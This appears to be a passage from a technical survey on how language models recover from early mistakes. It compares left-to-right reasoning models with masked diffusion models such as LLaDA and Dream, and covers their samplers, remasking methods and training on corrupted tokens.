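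| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 91.9% | 90.0% |

All seven models generate from left to right, yet their accuracy on GSM8K after a slip ranges from 9% to 89%. QwQ and R1 are reasoning models, trained to write a long chain of thought, including checks and false starts, before they answer. QwQ is less than half the size of the two 70B-class models but recovered far more often on GSM8K.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, shows that ordinary models often fail to use an ability they have. He placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own answer, then compared how often the model reached the right result:

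$$\text{blind spot}=1-\frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's answer}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}.$$

Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the average blind spot was 64.5%, meaning that moving an error from the user's message to the model's own answer cut the model's success by nearly two thirds. Reasoning models had small or negative blind spots.

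Tsui traced the difference to training data. In ordinary instruction datasets, the median example contained no correction markers such as "Wait" or "However", while in two datasets of text generated by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning examples cut its blind spot by 76%. Adding "Wait" after the error cut the average blind spot by 89% without any training. For Qwen3 32B with reasoning switched off, it raised the share of cases in which the model reached the right answer after an error of this kind from 4.5% to 79%.

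These interventions left the generation procedure unchanged, so the models' inability to delete tokens can't explain most of the original failures. A test of whether diffusion models recover better therefore needs to compare them with left-to-right models that have learned to correct themselves.

### How much of the beginning is wrong

Two large tests of reasoning models seem to disagree. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) found near-perfect recovery in most cases. They took nine open models and 600 maths problems that all nine could solve, then altered each model's reasoning at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. The seven kinds of alteration included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, random characters and an unrelated passage from Wikipedia. A model passed if at least five of eight continuations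 reached the right answer. Two of the strongest models, EXAONE Deep 32B and QwQ 32B, stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps in a row.

*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that models recovered poorly when their reasoning began with inserted text that was wrong or about a different question. The experiments used R1-Distill models, which are smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 92% of its original value. The models were good at recognising irrelevant reasoning when asked to judge it, but often continued it when it appeared as their own. With short irrelevant openings, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest.

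The studies differ mainly in how much clean context the model had. Most of von Recum and colleagues' alterations corrupted only one step, which came after the model's own correct reasoning. Yang and colleagues corrupted the beginning itself, sometimes with an entire line of reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. In that setting, even self-checking may not help. Of the 30 failures of the 70B model that they examined, 29 contained at least one moment of self-checking, but the model was checking its work on the wrong problem. Adding "But wait, let me think again" to fully developed wrong reasoning restored accuracy to at most about half its normal level.

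Von Recum and colleagues also found that models generally recovered less well from early alterations than from later ones. On logic problems, adding "Wait" after a piece of unrelated reasoning raised the pass rate by 20.5 percentage points when the alteration came 10% of the way through, but by 6.7 points when it came at 90%.

Recovery also requires more text. A wrong step lengthened the remaining reasoning by 9% to 32% in eight of the nine models, and by 390% in the other. A Wikipedia passage lengthened it by 53% to 665%. A fair comparison with diffusion should count this extra computation as well as any additional denoising steps.

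Errors can also take hold partway through an attempt. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) took failed attempts by Qwen3 4B at a mathematics competition, cut each at ten points and generated 16 new continuations from every cut. In the examples shown, early cuts often led to the right answer, but success dropped sharply at some point and stayed low. The paper uses this drop to choose where to cut. Software that discards the text after that point lets a left-to-right system delete text, although the model itself still only appends.

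### Inserted mistakes and natural ones

Nearly all these recovery rates come from mistakes that researchers inserted, which may be easier for a model to correct than its own. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured recovery from both kinds of mistake in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*. They inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of three distilled R1 models and Qwen3 4B.

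On GSM8K, Qwen3 explicitly corrected its reasoning in 42.7% of cases, compared with fewer than 6% for the R1 models. In 55% to 78% of cases, however, an R1 model gave the right final answer even though its reasoning had ended in the wrong result. To test whether the models were simply solving the problem again when they wrote the answer, Phan and colleagues hid the question at that stage, and the pattern persisted. They conclude that the models detect some errors internally without writing a correction.

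This hidden recovery was much rarer when no error had been inserted. Phan and colleagues report that it occurred on at most 1.9% of all questions, including the many on which the reasoning was already right. When the reasoning on a GSM8K question was wrong, the final answer was still right between 5% and 11% of the time, depending on the model, which is far below the rate for inserted errors.

The comparison isn't quite even, because the count excludes natural errors that a model fixes during its reasoning, and those that remain tend to be on problems the model finds hard. But in ordinary use, too, models make more mistakes on hard problems. When Tsui showed models their own uncorrected errors as if a user had made them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They probably didn't know how to fix some of the rest.

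A model can also carry information about an error without using it. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a simple classifier on models' internal states to predict whether their reasoning was correct. Given one correct and one incorrect example, it ranked the correct one higher 95% of the time. The models' stated confidence hardly differed, at 4.87 out of 5 for correct reasoning and 4.55 for incorrect. Attempts to use the internal signal to fix the errors failed.

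A model that finds an error may still fail to correct it. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) attributes most self-correction failures in four open models to not detecting the error during generation. But even when the models had the error's location, they solved fewer than 40% of the problems. Diffusion models with a remasking step also have to both detect errors and correct them.

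### Where tolerance comes from

Instruction tuning, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, seems to matter for tolerating corruption as well as correcting it. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested this with corruption that a human reader wouldn't see. Software normally divides a given text into tokens in one fixed way, but the vocabulary allows others. For example, "cat" can be a single token, or "c" followed by "at". They gave models prompts divided at random or into single characters, which the models had not been trained on.

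Across 20 benchmarks, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct kept 93.4% of its normal performance when its input was split into tokens at random and 90.8% when it was split into single characters. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct kept 87.7% and 79.4%, and OLMo 2 7B Instruct kept 73.1% and 62.0%.

Base models, which have had no instruction tuning, performed badly. When their prompts were split into single characters, at most 32% of the words they wrote were common English words, and they produced spellings such as "haviin". Some of this output still showed that the model had understood the question. Zheng and colleagues argue that both kinds of model interpret the odd tokens as misspellings. A base model treats the prompt as text to continue and imitates its apparent mistakes, while an instruction-tuned model has learned that the response is a separate turn and needn't share the prompt's style. When the researchers varied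 the tuning procedure, they found that this separation mattered most.

This fits with the blind spot Tsui describes. Ordinary instruction tuning teaches a model not to copy errors from the user's turn, but does much less about errors in the model's own turn. When someone else writes the beginning of a harmful response, that text also goes in the model's turn.

It also means that tests of an instruction-tuned Dream need the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 as their baseline, not the base model.

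Tolerance also doesn't require training on noise, although the original argument for diffusion suggested it did. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) found that small transformers trained only on clean sequences could still give correct outputs when parts of the input were missing or wrong. Early layers partly repaired the damage at the corrupted positions, and later layers carried that repair through to the output. Garg and Beck also studied this behaviour in five pretrained language models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. How it compares with diffusion models' handling of prompt typos is a separate empirical question.

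In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2026), Liu Peng and Yaochu Jin compare left-to-right and diffusion models trained on noisy data, but they don't test whether a trained model can recover from a wrong token. When half the target tokens in the training text were random, a small GPT-2 model's loss on clean text rose from 2.87 to 3.59, which they call modest. The diffusion models generate images from a class label such as "frog". When half the training labels were wrong, the share of images that matched the requested class fell from 94.1% to 40.6% on a ten-class dataset.

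Even as a comparison of training noise, the contrast is weaker than it looks, because both models mostly reproduced the noise they trained on, and the same amount of noise looks very different on the two scores. A language model that learned its noisy data perfectly would give half its probability to random tokens, which alone would raise the loss on clean text by about ln 2, or 0.69; the actual rise was 0.72. An image model that learned its noisy data perfectly would produce the requested class only about half the time.

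## Can a masked diffusion model undo its own early mistakes?

With their standard samplers, the masked diffusion models LLaDA and Dream cannot revise a token after committing it. A left-to-right model can't either, so it can correct an early mistake only by writing more text after it. Many researchers expect diffusion models to do better. For example, *DiG-Plan* (2026), a paper on planning which software tools to call, cites LLaDA and Dream as examples of an approach that lets a model "revise early decisions".

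### Why committed tokens stay

Wang, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling*, trace this limit to the mathematics of masked diffusion. Suppose half of a 100-token response is visible and the next step should raise the share to 60%. Each of the 50 masked positions then has a 20% chance of becoming visible, while each of the 50 visible tokens is certain to stay unchanged. This is because the noise used in training only turns tokens into masks, and generation reverses that process, so it only turns masks into tokens.

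The remasking in LLaDA and Dream doesn't change this. *NAVIRA* (Fomenko, Kryzhanovskiy and colleagues, 2026) points out that the remasking typically covers only tokens from the current step.

When a masked diffusion model appears to correct itself, often only its draft predictions have changed, and the sampler discards most of those at each step. For example, the model might predict "Lyon" for a position at step 3 and "Paris" at step 10. This looks like a repair, but if the sampler never committed "Lyon", the network never received it as input and no later token built on it. These drafts often settle early. *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding* (2025) found that LLaDA and Dream could give the correct answer after half the usual steps in up to 99% of cases.

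Liao and Li (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the State*, tested whether new evidence changes an answer the model has already committed. They ran Dream and LLaDA on arithmetic problems with 32 denoising steps and inserted a message into the response partway through. The message contained correct evidence, false evidence, or a notice that no evidence was available. In all 395 cases where the model had committed its answer before the message was inserted, the answer was the same whichever message it received.

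An answer that was still masked could change, but not always for the better. In these cases, correct evidence raised Dream's accuracy by 33.7 percentage points and lowered LLaDA's by 11.9 points, compared with no evidence.

### How parallel predictions go wrong

Some early mistakes come from the sampler and would occur even with a perfect network. Suppose a prompt asks for a city in California, the only possible answers are "Los Angeles" and "San Diego", and they are equally likely. The network correctly gives "Los" and "San" 50% each in the first position, and "Angeles" and "Diego" 50% each in the second. If the sampler fills both positions in the same step, it draws the two words independently:

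| First word | Followed by "Angeles" | Followed by "Diego" |
|---|---|---|
| Los | 25% | 25% |
| San | 25% | 25% |

Half of the answers name a city that doesn't exist. Filling one position first prevents this, because once "Los" is visible, the network gives "Angeles" a probability of 100%.

Always taking the most likely word can make things worse. Suppose the probabilities are 40% for Los Angeles, 30% for San Diego and 30% for San Jose. The most likely first word is "San", at 60%, and the most likely second word is "Angeles", at 40%, so a sampler that fills in both words at once writes "San Angeles" every time.

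The risk grows with length. If a text contains ten independent pairs like the one in the table and the sampler fills each pair in a single step, the chance that all ten are right is 1 in 1,024.

### How many steps are enough

Feng, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model*, turned this problem into a theorem. They define the sequence error rate as the probability that a model produces a sequence that is impossible in the target language:

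$$\mathrm{SER}(p)=1-\sum_{x\,:\,q(x)>0}p(x),$$

where q is the true distribution and p is the model's. In the two-city example, the rate is 0.5 when the sampler fills both words at once. Feng and colleagues prove that there is a simple artificial language, with a vocabulary of 16 symbols, for which a number of steps equal to some fixed fraction of the text's length still leaves an error rate above one half. The number of steps must therefore grow at least in proportion to length, as it does for a left-to-right model.

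The theorem assumes that the network's prediction is within a small distance of the true distribution at every masked position in every partly masked text. A companion result shows that enough steps can make the error rate as low as desired, but only if the allowed prediction error shrinks as the text gets longer.

Fluency takes much less computation. Feng and colleagues prove that, for languages in which each token depends only on a fixed number of preceding tokens, a masked diffusion model can come close to the best possible perplexity in a number of steps that doesn't depend on the text's length. Perplexity measures how surprising a text's tokens are on average, so a text can score well despite a few impossible combinations.

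Their experiments show the same split between perplexity and validity. On artificial languages with sequences of up to 512 tokens, about 64 steps were enough to match a left-to-right model's perplexity. At 2,048 steps the diffusion models still produced some invalid sequences, while the left-to-right models produced none. Each position becomes visible at a random time, so several tokens can appear in the same step even when there are more steps than tokens. If each of 512 tokens were equally likely to appear at any of 2,048 steps, about 64 pairs would share a step on average.

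Li and Cai (2025), in *A Convergence Theory for Diffusion Language Models*, give a more general bound. For T steps of roughly equal size and a text of L tokens,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_{\text{output}})\big]\le\frac{C}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{L}I(X_i;X_{-i})+\varepsilon_{\text{train}}.$$

The left side is the average divergence between the distributions of real text and the model's output, which is zero when the two are identical. I(Xᵢ; X₋ᵢ) is the mutual information between token i and the rest of the text, which measures how much the other tokens help predict token i. C is a constant, and the last term is the network's prediction error.

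In the two-city example, each word fully determines the other, and the mutual information is 1 bit per word. The exact version of the bound depends on the largest number of tokens filled in one step. When the sampler fills both words together, the divergence is bounded by 1 bit, which is also its true value. When the sampler fills them one at a time, the bound is zero.

If each token shares a similar amount of information with the rest of the text, the sum grows with length, so the number of steps must again grow in proportion to length to keep the total error constant. Li and Cai also prove that for some schedules the error falls no faster than 1/T. Filling in one token at a time removes this source of error but gives up the speed of parallel generation, as *Confidence-Based Decoding is Provably Efficient for Diffusion Language Models under Random Ordering* (2026) notes.

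Li and Cai's assumption about the network is milder than Feng and colleagues' because it concerns the average error over randomly masked real text, not the error on every possible input. Both assumptions define accuracy as the right prediction given correct visible tokens, so neither covers how the network behaves when a visible token is wrong. The training error in Li and Cai's bound stays the same however large T becomes. In these results, extra steps prevent clashes between tokens that the sampler would otherwise fill together, but they don't repair a wrong token that is already there.

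### Where the sampler starts

In both theories, the sampler picks positions at random, whereas LLaDA and Dream usually fill the positions where the network is most confident. With this confidence rule, more steps can make the output worse. In *Early Decisions Matter* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026), LLaDA generated 256-token responses without dividing them into blocks. It generally did better with fewer steps on two sets of maths problems and two sets of puzzles.

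Kim and colleagues traced the problem to the first few tokens the sampler commits. When the whole response is blank, the network's most confident prediction is that the last position holds an end-of-text token, the symbol that fills unused space after an answer. The sampler commits that token first. Its neighbours then become easier to predict, so the sampler fills them next and works backwards towards the prompt. They call this tendency to fill adjacent positions proximity bias. In 128-step runs on GSM8K, end-of-text tokens took up an average of 144.6 of the 256 positions, leaving less room for the working. With fewer steps, and so more tokens per step, the average fell to 99.

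In 32-step runs, accuracy was 52.5% when the model chose the first positions at random and then always took the likeliest token. It was 45.0% when the model chose positions by confidence and tokens with some randomness throughout. Randomising the positions at a later step instead was much less effective.

Kim and colleagues then measured how much the opening steps determine the result. For each problem, they generated 256 runs with different first positions and sorted them by whether the final answer was right. They kept the first four of 32 steps from a sample of runs and regenerated the rest with random token choices. Continuations from successful runs were right 69.1% of the time, compared with 36.1% for those from failed runs.

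Hard problems produce more failed runs than easy ones, so part of this gap is probably due to problem difficulty. The sampler never changed the tokens from those first four steps, so the 36.1% of runs that reached a right answer either did so despite errors in those tokens or had no errors there.

*Empirical Analysis of Decoding Biases in Masked Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that confidence-based samplers start at the edges of the response and favour trivial tokens such as spaces and full stops. These samplers were still the most accurate option on Sudoku, so the best decoding order depends on the task. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) found that masked diffusion models rely most on information close to the position they are predicting. It suggests this happens because the 1/t factor in the training loss gives more weight to lightly masked texts, where nearby words are usually enough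 to make the prediction.

Dividing the response into blocks prevents the sampler from starting at the end, but it also restricts the order in which the model can generate tokens. *Why Diffusion Language Models Struggle with Truly Parallel (Non-Autoregressive) Decoding?* (Li, Muhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that fast diffusion models often drift towards left-to-right generation even without that restriction.

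Confidence can also be misleading when the model has learned the task well. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) trained a small model to add numbers, where a carry may have to pass through many digits. The model solved every test case when the sampler filled in the digits from right to left, the order in which carries travel, but it got 0.8% of the problems with the longest carries wrong when the sampler went in order of confidence. Training on partial answers that followed the confidence order raised that error rate to 9.2%.

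### What a flexible order is good for

Flexible order helps because a model can leave an early position blank until it has worked out what belongs there. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Thinking Out of Order* by asking models to put the answer before the reasoning. A left-to-right model then has to commit to an answer before writing any working, while a diffusion model can fill in the working first.

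On GSM8K, LLaDA solved about 55% of problems whether the answer came first or last, while Qwen2.5 7B solved about 23% when the answer came first. Yu and colleagues also built a benchmark of 1,000 problems that each require a calculation with several numbers hidden in a long passage. They tried several rules for the order in which LLaDA fills positions.

| Model and order of filling | Reasoning first | Answer first | Relative drop |
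|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, left to right | 91.8% | 29.4% | 68.0% |
| LLaDA, highest confidence | 69.0% | 57.3% | 17.0% |
| LLaDA, widest gap between top two tokens | 74.7% | 60.0% | 19.7% |
| LLaDA, lowest entropy | 60.4% | 54.5% | 9.8% |
| LLaDA, random | 60.1% | 51.1% | 15.0% |
| LLaDA, left to right | 64.0% | 47.2% | 26.3% |

Yu and colleagues attribute LLaDA's stability to its sampler leaving harder answers until later, because the network has lower confidence in them. On problems that only required adding three numbers, the whole answer was visible after an average of 10 of the 256 steps, compared with 203 for the hardest formula. When they forced LLaDA to work from left to right, it committed the answer within about 10 to 13 steps at every level of difficulty.

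The table supports only part of this explanation. Filling in tokens by confidence instead of from left to right raised LLaDA's answer-first accuracy by 10 points. But even when LLaDA filled in tokens from left to right, its relative drop was far smaller than Qwen's, so much of the difference must come from something else, such as training. Random order also gave a slightly smaller relative drop than confidence order, although it was less accurate overall.

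Dream's training seems to matter too. Its relative gap on GSM8K was about 46%, between LLaDA's and Qwen's. Yu and colleagues suggest that Dream inherited some sensitivity to order from the left-to-right model it was initialized from.

Postponing the answer also fails sometimes. It works best when the reasoning is clearly easier to predict than the answer. On problems of the form X + Y − Z, finding the numbers and combining them were about equally hard, so the model often committed to an answer too early. Accuracy levelled off at around 55% after 20 steps, and the later steps couldn't correct the errors. On the hardest problems, the model committed to an answer much later but got only 1 of 109 right because it couldn't do the calculation.

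A longer response made it harder to find the right order. With room for 64 tokens, LLaDA's drafts contained nearly all of the hidden numbers within 4 to 11 steps. With room for 256 tokens, this took 20 to 87 steps. Longer problems need the extra room for reasoning, so the benefit may be weakest on those problems, where it would be most useful.

Qwen was still the better model on this benchmark if you can choose whether the reasoning or the answer comes first. It scored 91.8% when it reasoned first, and software could then move the answer to the top.

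### Samplers that reopen committed tokens

Wang and colleagues designed a sampler called ReMDM that can turn committed tokens back into masks. It works with an existing masked diffusion model without further training. At each step it does the following:

1. The network predicts a token for every masked position.
2. The sampler turns each visible token back into a mask with a small probability σ.
3. It fills enough of the positions that were already masked to keep the total number of visible tokens on schedule.

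In the earlier example, a 100-token response should go from 50 visible tokens to 60. With σ at 0.1, ReMDM remasks 5 of the visible tokens on average. To reach 60, it must then fill 15 of the 50 positions that were already masked instead of 10, which raises each one's chance of being filled from 20% to 30%. The model predicts the remasked tokens again in later steps, when more of the response is visible.

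In the simplest version, every visible token is equally likely to be remasked, so the sampler doesn't need to detect errors. It relies on the network to restore good tokens and replace bad ones. Another version is more likely to remask tokens that had low confidence when the sampler filled them in. A token with confidence near 0 is at most 2.7 times as likely to be remasked as one with confidence near 1. The sampler doesn't update the confidence score as the surrounding text changes, so a mistake that had a high score at first keeps it.

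For the longer runs, Wang and colleagues had the model fill 90% of the response normally, use half of all the steps to remask and refill tokens, and then finish the response. With 1,024 steps and σ at 0.02, this remasks each position about nine times on average.

The sampler was tested on 1,024-token texts from a small model trained on web pages. The table shows MAUVE scores, which compare generated texts with real ones for both quality and variety, on a scale where real text scores 1.

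| Denoising steps | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain masked diffusion | 0.015 | 0.023 | 0.031 | 0.042 | 0.037 | 0.035 |
| ReMDM | 0.057 | 0.216 | 0.350 | 0.403 | 0.610 | 0.656 |

A left-to-right model with the same architecture scored 0.760 using 1,024 network passes. ReMDM came fairly close but needed four times as many passes. Each pass also takes more computation in a standard diffusion model, because it reprocesses the whole sequence, while a left-to-right model can reuse stored results for earlier tokens.

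The plain sampler's score didn't improve between 1,024 and 4,096 steps, even though the increase cuts the number of token pairs that share a step to about a quarter. This suggests that most of the remaining damage came from the network's own errors and the text built on them, which extra steps alone can't remove. ReMDM did improve with more steps, which suggests that reopening tokens can remove some of that damage.

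The gains on a large model were much smaller. Wang and colleagues applied ReMDM to LLaDA with responses of up to 32 tokens. Accuracy on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, rose from 45.2% to 46.1%. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual knowledge, one score rose from 27.1 to 29.5. That score measures how much closer the responses were to correct answers than to false ones. In responses this short, an early error has few other tokens to affect.

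Fomenko and colleagues' sampler, NAVIRA, addresses a different weakness. It builds on PRISM, which trains an extra component to score how likely each visible token is to be correct. PRISM finds suspect tokens and predicts new ones in the same network pass, so a suspect token still influences the new predictions. If a draft about France contains "Japan" by mistake, PRISM may remask "Japan" but write "yen" elsewhere in the same step.

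NAVIRA uses two passes per step. The first scores the visible tokens, and the sampler then remasks some of the suspect ones. It chooses them partly at random, favoring low scores, because always taking the lowest-scoring tokens tends to reopen the same positions repeatedly. The second pass predicts new tokens from the text that remains. Because this pass doubles the computation in each step, Fomenko and colleagues compared samplers with the same total number of passes, using a model with 170 million parameters. Lower perplexity means more fluent text, and higher entropy means more varied text.

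| Sampler | Perplexity, 256 passes | Entropy, 256 passes | Perplexity, 1,024 passes | Entropy, 1,024 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain masked diffusion | 72.17 | 5.65 | 67.01 | 5.62 |
| ReMDM | 9.71 | 1.10 | 24.44 | 1.68 |
| PRISM | 15.85 | 5.17 | 7.59 | 4.75 |
| NAVIRA, lowest scores only | 6.42 | 4.49 | 1.94 | 2.91 |
| NAVIRA, partly random | 12.94 | 4.96 | 2.69 | 3.30 |

At 256 passes, the partly random version of NAVIRA was more fluent than PRISM and only slightly less varied. At 1,024 passes, its text had become repetitive, which explains its very low perplexity. Wang and colleagues show how misleading perplexity can be with a text that repeats the word "love" and has a perplexity of 1.5. They also measured entropies of 5.2 to 5.4 for ReMDM, far above the values in this table, so ReMDM's results seem to depend heavily on the settings.

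Fomenko and colleagues also had a large language model rate the texts out of 10. At 256 passes, a partly random version of NAVIRA scored 3.68 and PRISM scored 3.29. PRISM with random selection but no second pass scored 3.57, so most of the 0.39-point improvement came from the randomness. They didn't include a left-to-right model. All the texts were written without a prompt, so the experiment doesn't measure whether NAVIRA can correct a wrong answer.

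In its addition experiments, *The Confidence Shortcut* found that remasking digits during generation, so the model could predict them again, didn't reliably correct the errors, even though choosing which digit to revise took 33 network queries per round.

Liao and Li's experiments help explain why. They gave Dream, LLaDA and a related model, iLLaDA, 150 multiple-choice questions that required combining several facts. The models wrote their reasoning and an answer over 32 steps, and received correct evidence at step 20. Without remasking, accuracy was 41.3%. Remasking only the answer at step 24 raised it to only 55.6%, because the old reasoning often led the model back to its old answer. Remasking both the reasoning and the answer raised it to 96.7%.

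The improvement depended on the evidence in the inserted message. Remasking everything gave an accuracy of only 33.6% when the message contained no evidence, and the models chose the false answer 90% of the time when the evidence was false. When the models had to write a short answer instead of choosing one, remasking the reasoning as well as the answer gave an extra benefit of 46 points for LLaDA and 63 for iLLaDA, but only 1 for Dream.

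Liao and Li also tested whether remasking less of the reasoning would be enough. They ranked the reasoning tokens by how much each one affected the answer, then remasked the most influential ones along with the answer. The best of these partial resets reached 70% accuracy, compared with 99% for remasking all the reasoning.

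## Does training on corrupted text teach a diffusion model to repair it?

A remasking sampler needs a way to tell which tokens are wrong. Ordinary masked training gives the network little chance to learn this because visible tokens never contain noise and so are left out of the loss, as von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues explain in *Generalized Interpolating Discrete Diffusion* (2025). According to *Guided Star-Shaped Masked Diffusion*, a model trained this way learns to treat visible tokens as unchangeable.

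In *Learn from Your Mistakes*, Schiff, Belhasin and colleagues (2026) gave a conventionally fine-tuned LLaDA a sampler that could overwrite committed tokens, to test whether the model could correct errors. It failed to do so because its predictions at visible positions were mostly uninformative.

The obvious remedy is to replace some tokens in the training text with wrong ones and train the network to restore the originals. How well this works depends largely on the choice of wrong tokens.

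### How much doubt the training noise justifies

The earlier example of "Japan" in a text about France is one case of a general formula. Let e be the share of visible tokens that the training noise replaces with random ones, V the size of the vocabulary, and p the probability that the surrounding text gives to the token in question. By Bayes' rule, the chance that this token is corrupted is

$$P(\text{corrupted})=\frac{e/V}{e/V+(1-e)\,p}.$$

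The table applies the formula to a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

| Share of visible tokens replaced in training | p = 0.0000001 | p = 0.000001 | p = 0.00001 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (masking only) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 96% | 69% | 18% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 99.5% | 95% | 67% | 2% |

A model that learned perfectly from masking alone would treat every visible token as correct, however absurd. If training also replaced 10% of visible tokens with random ones, the model would reject absurd tokens but accept nearly all of those with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right. Many real mistakes are plausible enough to be accepted this way, such as a wrong digit or the name of a neighbouring country. More random noise barely helps. Replacing half the visible tokens raises the probability the model assigns to such a token being noise to only 2%, and it leaves half the visible context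 as noise.

Noise that resembles real mistakes does more. If q is the probability that a training error at this position produces this particular token, then q takes the place of 1/V:

$$P(\text{corrupted})=\frac{e\,q}{e\,q+(1-e)\,p}.$$

If the errors come from the model's own predictions, made with the same context it has when it checks them, then q equals p and the chance of an error is e, or 10%, for every token. That is much higher than 0.2%, but it doesn't show which tokens are wrong. To find them, the model needs more context when it checks a token than it had when it wrote it. For example, if the model gave "Japan" a 1% chance when half the text was blank, but only 0.01% given the finished text, the chance that "Japan" is an error rises to 92%.

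These figures assume a model that has learned its training noise perfectly. Real networks can do better or worse. A masked model can still give a visible token a low probability, because what it learned from filling in masks may carry over to visible tokens, even though its training doesn't reward this.

### Repairing random tokens

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DSL-LLaDA*, taught the instruction-tuned LLaDA to handle unreliable tokens with a short burst of extra training. Their method replaces the choice between a visible token and a mask with a sliding scale. It represents each token as a point e on a sphere in 100 dimensions and feeds the network a noisy version of that point:

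$$z=\gamma\,e+\sqrt{\gamma}\,\epsilon,$$

where ε is random Gaussian noise and γ sets the strength of the signal. At γ = 0 nothing of the token remains, so the position acts like a mask. At high γ the token is clear. In between, the noisy point often resembles some other token, so the network regularly sees misleading input. It has to predict the original token at every position, including the clear ones.

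The extra training lasted 1,000 steps and covered at most about 66 million tokens, a tiny amount compared with LLaDA's original training. Yu and colleagues also trained two other copies of LLaDA for the same number of steps on the same data. One continued with ordinary masking, and the other used their version of XDLM, a method in which 10% of the noise is random tokens and the rest is masks.

They then replaced some of the tokens in 100 Wikipedia passages with random ones and ran each model once over the text. The last column shows the calculated result for a 100-token text with ten wrong tokens if the software accepted every prediction.

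| Model | Wrong tokens fixed, 10% corrupted | Clean tokens kept, 10% corrupted | Wrong tokens fixed, 50% corrupted | Clean tokens kept, 50% corrupted | Errors left out of 100 tokens, starting from 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 13.1% | 90.9% | 1.1% | 87.4% | 16.9 |
| LLaDA, more masked training | 17.2% | 92.0% | 3.5% | 87.3% | 15.5 |
| XDLM | 70.8% | 82.0% | 33.3% | 45.7% | 19.1 |
| DSL-LLaDA | 64.3% | 99.0% | 21.5% | 98.1% | 4.5 |

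More masked training made little difference, so the improvement comes from the noise. XDLM fixed the most errors, but it also changed 18% of the clean tokens, which would leave the text with nearly twice as many errors as it started with. Some of those changes may be acceptable alternatives, since the test counts any departure from the original as an error. Even so, a high repair rate doesn't show that a model improves the text unless we also know how many clean tokens it changes.

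DSL-LLaDA's advantage shrank in a larger test. On 1,000 passages with 10% corruption, it fixed 66.1% of the wrong tokens but kept only 95.0% of the clean ones. At those rates, ten errors per 100 tokens would fall to about eight, compared with four or five in the smaller test.

Training on noisy context also made models more tolerant of corrupted tokens. Yu and colleagues masked 30% of the tokens, corrupted half of the rest and measured how often each model filled the masks correctly. The two models trained on noisy context were right 23% to 30% of the time, compared with about 12% for the two trained only with masks.

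DSL-LLaDA did much worse on plausible errors. When the wrong tokens were substituted names and numbers, it fixed only 3.0% of them, compared with 15.1% for the original LLaDA and 30.3% for XDLM. As the formula would suggest, it had become good at detecting nonsense but treated almost everything else as correct. XDLM's result is harder to explain this way, because XDLM was also trained on random tokens. It kept 92% of the clean tokens, about the same as LLaDA, so it wasn't just rewriting more of the text. Evidently, some of what a model learns from random noise can transfer to plausible errors.

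The form of the noise also matters. In one variant of DSL-LLaDA, each position independently received either a strong signal or almost none. This raised the share of similar-meaning substitutions the model fixed from 19.5% to 77.4%, while it still kept 98.5% of clean tokens. However, this test was easier than the others. The version that scored 19.5% on it had fixed only 1.7% of a hand-made set of such substitutions.

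### Finding the wrong token in a program

Most text has many acceptable versions, which makes repair hard to score. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Corrective Diffusion Language Models*, avoided this problem by testing repair on computer programs. Their Code Revision Benchmark takes correct solutions to short Python exercises and replaces between one and five tokens with others of the same type, such as `<` for `>`, one variable name for another, or 0 for 2. It keeps only the altered programs that fail their tests. A model succeeds if its revised program passes.

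At each revision step, the model calculates its confidence in every visible token, which is the probability it gives that token. The sampler turns every token with a confidence of 0.9 or less back into a mask, and the model fills in the masks. Successful repair therefore depends on the model giving low confidence to the wrong tokens and high confidence to the rest.

Standard masked models were poor at identifying wrong tokens by their confidence. In programs with a single wrong token, that token had the lowest confidence in only 17.8% of cases for LLaDA and 9.4% for Dream, though it was among the five lowest in 77% and 59% of cases, respectively. Dream's average confidence was 0.578 lower for wrong tokens than for correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. But a program contains many correct tokens, and usually at least one of them scored lower than the wrong token.

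Dream nevertheless repaired 77.6% of these programs in a single step, and LLaDA repaired 55.2%. Remasking every doubtful token can remove the wrong one along with several correct ones, and the model can often fill them all in correctly from the rest of the program. Extra steps helped LLaDA but not Dream, whose pass rate fell from 77.6% to 73.2% after four steps. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to the sampler overwriting correct tokens while leaving errors in place.

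Their remedy adds a second term to the masked training loss. After masking part of the text, the procedure replaces each remaining token with a random wrong one with a probability of 10%. If M is the set of masked positions and N the set of replaced ones, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\ell_i+\frac{\lambda}{|N|}\sum_{i\in N}\ell_i,\qquad \ell_i=-\log p_\theta(x_i^{*}\mid z),$$

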